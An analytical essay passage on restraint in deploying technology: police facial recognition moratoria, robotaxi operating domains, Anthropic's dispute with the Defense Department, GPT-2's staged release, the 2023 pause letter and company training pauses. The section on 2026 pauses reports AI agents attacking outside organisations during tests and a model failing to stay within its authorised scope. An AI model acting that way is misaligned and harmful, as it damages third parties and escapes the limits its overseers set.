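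In June 2020 Amazon, a supplier of facial recognition software, suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for one year. Its announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, said the company hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, as Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported. Computer Weekly notes that the company gave no explanation. The police could still buy facial recognition software from other firms, including Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from social media.

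Cities have abandoned other police technology for a reason closer to the critics' own, which is that they found too little evidence that it worked. Chicago ended a program that listed people at high risk of involvement in violence after independent evaluations found little evidence that it reduced crime, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). Los Angeles dropped two prediction programs after audits and public criticism.

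San Diego stopped using licence-plate readers in November 2026 because the police had used them to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously to withdraw permission, five months after a majority had voted to continue the contract. The police denied any misuse. The readers had apparently worked as intended, so better accuracy would not have answered the council's objection. The cameras stayed up until the city could agree with the supplier on removing them.

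### Self-driving cars in mapped areas

Robotaxi companies limit deployment to certain places. A company maps a district in detail, tests its cars there and programs them not to leave. Engineers call the permitted combination of roads, speeds and weather the operational design domain. This restriction follows from the diagnosis about training data, because it keeps the cars close to the conditions the company prepared them for.

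Broussard wanted more restraint than that. She devoted a chapter of her 2018 book to self-driving cars and, according to Altschuler, insisted that they would never be safe. In her interview with New Humanist she said only that the technology was not good enough for everyday use, which was a reasonable judgement at the time. One of her arguments was that a cheap device for jamming satellite navigation could make a driverless taxi crash. Jamming would seriously endanger a car that relied on satellites alone, but Waymo's cars also find their position by comparing laser scans of the street with a stored map.

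Her other example was the computer-controlled lift in her building, which took her to the wrong floor a few times a month. She asked how anyone could trust a self-driving car if engineers couldn't get a lift right. But the lift also shows how an unreliable computer can be used safely, because separate brakes stop a lift from falling.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is the best evidence that gradual expansion can work. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It calculated that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

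The comparison comes from the company, and human crash rates are hard to match exactly to its routes. It is also too early to draw firm conclusions about deaths, since 127 million miles is less than half the death-free distance that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary. The evidence on injuries is much stronger and counts against Broussard's claim that such cars would never be safe, but it does not show that they would be equally safe on roads where Waymo has chosen not to operate.

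Cruise, Waymo's main rival, expanded less successfully. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian came two months later. The car was inside its permitted area, but its software was not prepared for such an unusual accident. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors eventually gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

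Unusual events can happen even on well-mapped streets. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Stopping was safer than guessing, but it could have blocked an ambulance.

### Fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the critics' reason for restraint, unreliability, became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons.

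He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, and said they might eventually be important for national defence. Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Its refusal was therefore provisional, like a ban on facial recognition based on error rates. People who think a machine should never decide to kill would object even to a perfectly reliable weapon, and their position is closer to Broussard's limit on what people should do with technology. The objection to surveillance was about misuse, since a more accurate system would make mass surveillance easier.

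The government answered that private companies should not decide how the armed forces use the products they buy. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged that designation in court. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department and said its contract also had limits. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of a use it considered unsafe, but it could not determine what the military would do.

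### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, an early example of a developer limiting a release because of possible misuse. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

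This was the same model whose muddled answers Marcus collected for his 2020 paper. His criticism and OpenAI's fear are compatible, because a model too unreliable for people who want true answers may still be useful for producing propaganda. A propagandist may need only fluent text, and can throw away any output that makes no sense.

Staged release gave researchers nine months to study the model and develop ways of detecting its output, but it could not keep the technology secret for long. In August 2019, two graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. There was no obvious misuse, perhaps because the fear was exaggerated or because the delay helped, and OpenAI's experience alone can't show which.

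### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus signed it, along with many people who feared superintelligence far more than he did.

The letter combined all three reasons for restraint. It asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", a worry close to Marcus's own, and whether humanity should risk losing control of civilisation. It also asked developers to use the pause to make existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. Marcus told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but its spirit was right.

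The proposed pause in training was aimed at the wrong stage to remedy unreliable AI. It would have delayed the next generation of models while allowing continued use of GPT-4 and every faulty system already in offices and hospitals. Restricting medical advice or automated hiring would have followed more directly from Marcus's diagnosis. A pause in training makes more sense for someone who fears what the next model will be able to do.

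No leading laboratory announced a six-month pause in response. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, introduced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused some of their work in 2026 after AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and use with tools. It said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

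OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This failure of reliability matters mainly because the model is so capable, since a program that can't get into a computer network does little harm by ignoring an instruction to stay out.

A model can be highly competent at a task but unreliable at keeping to its limits, so worries about incompetence and dangerous capability can apply to the same system, though the late-2010s critics usually treated them as competing concerns. Making such a model better at its tasks would increase the danger unless it also became more obedient.

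These incidents also show a weakness in holding back only from deployment. The agents caused harm during testing, before any customer used them for that purpose. A company that withholds a model from the public but gives it tools and network access internally has restricted only who may use it. To contain this kind of risk, it has to restrict training and testing too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for a time.

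### Benefits forgone

Altschuler complained that Broussard's book neglected the benefits of digital technology. The same complaint applies to any argument for restraint that counts only the harm a system does. Milwaukee's police union made this complaint after the moratorium, in a statement reproduced in FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. The union said that removing an investigative tool doesn't remove crime and may shift the danger to residents and officers.

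These benefits are difficult to measure. San Diego's police credited their 500 cameras with helping to solve 941 cases since 2023, and Tracol reports that Austrian police identified 83 suspects in 581 uses of facial recognition, or about 14%. Neither figure shows how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. Tracol also cites the US Commission on Civil Rights, which found no clear quantified evidence that facial recognition benefits law enforcement. People who would have avoided a crime under a different policy never learn of it, so they can't sue or speak to reporters as victims of false matches can.

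Driverless cars offer the clearest case for accepting an imperfect system. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on certain roads, and driverless cars would kill 900. Waiting five years for a better car would then mean 500 more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves did a much more detailed version of this calculation for the RAND Corporation in 2017. They found that introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting until the cars were nearly perfect.

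The result depends on cars improving through use and on the public tolerating their mistakes in the meantime. Cruise lost its permits after one badly handled crash, so deploying too early may also delay the benefits. The calculation also requires good evidence that the first cars are safer, which no one, including Uber, had in 2018.

### Competitors who do not wait

If a company delays a product while a rival sells something similar, the company loses customers and the public still faces much the same risk. Police could still buy from other suppliers during Amazon's moratorium, and the students who copied GPT-2 did not need OpenAI's permission. A law can bind every company in a territory, which is one reason Altman and Brockman later asked for common safety standards.

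In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

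The argument for the change is that if only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the most powerful models. This is plausible, but it assumes that the company that keeps going really is more careful, which every competitor can believe about itself, and that its pause would not encourage others to slow down. The new condition also weakens the policy in a close race, when it is most needed because a company is most tempted to neglect safeguards.

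Anthropic still showed some restraint after dropping the promise, suspending some of its training and testing six months later. But that pause followed harm to other organisations, whereas the promise was meant to stop development before inadequate safeguards led to harm. Anthropic also decided for itself how long the pause would last.
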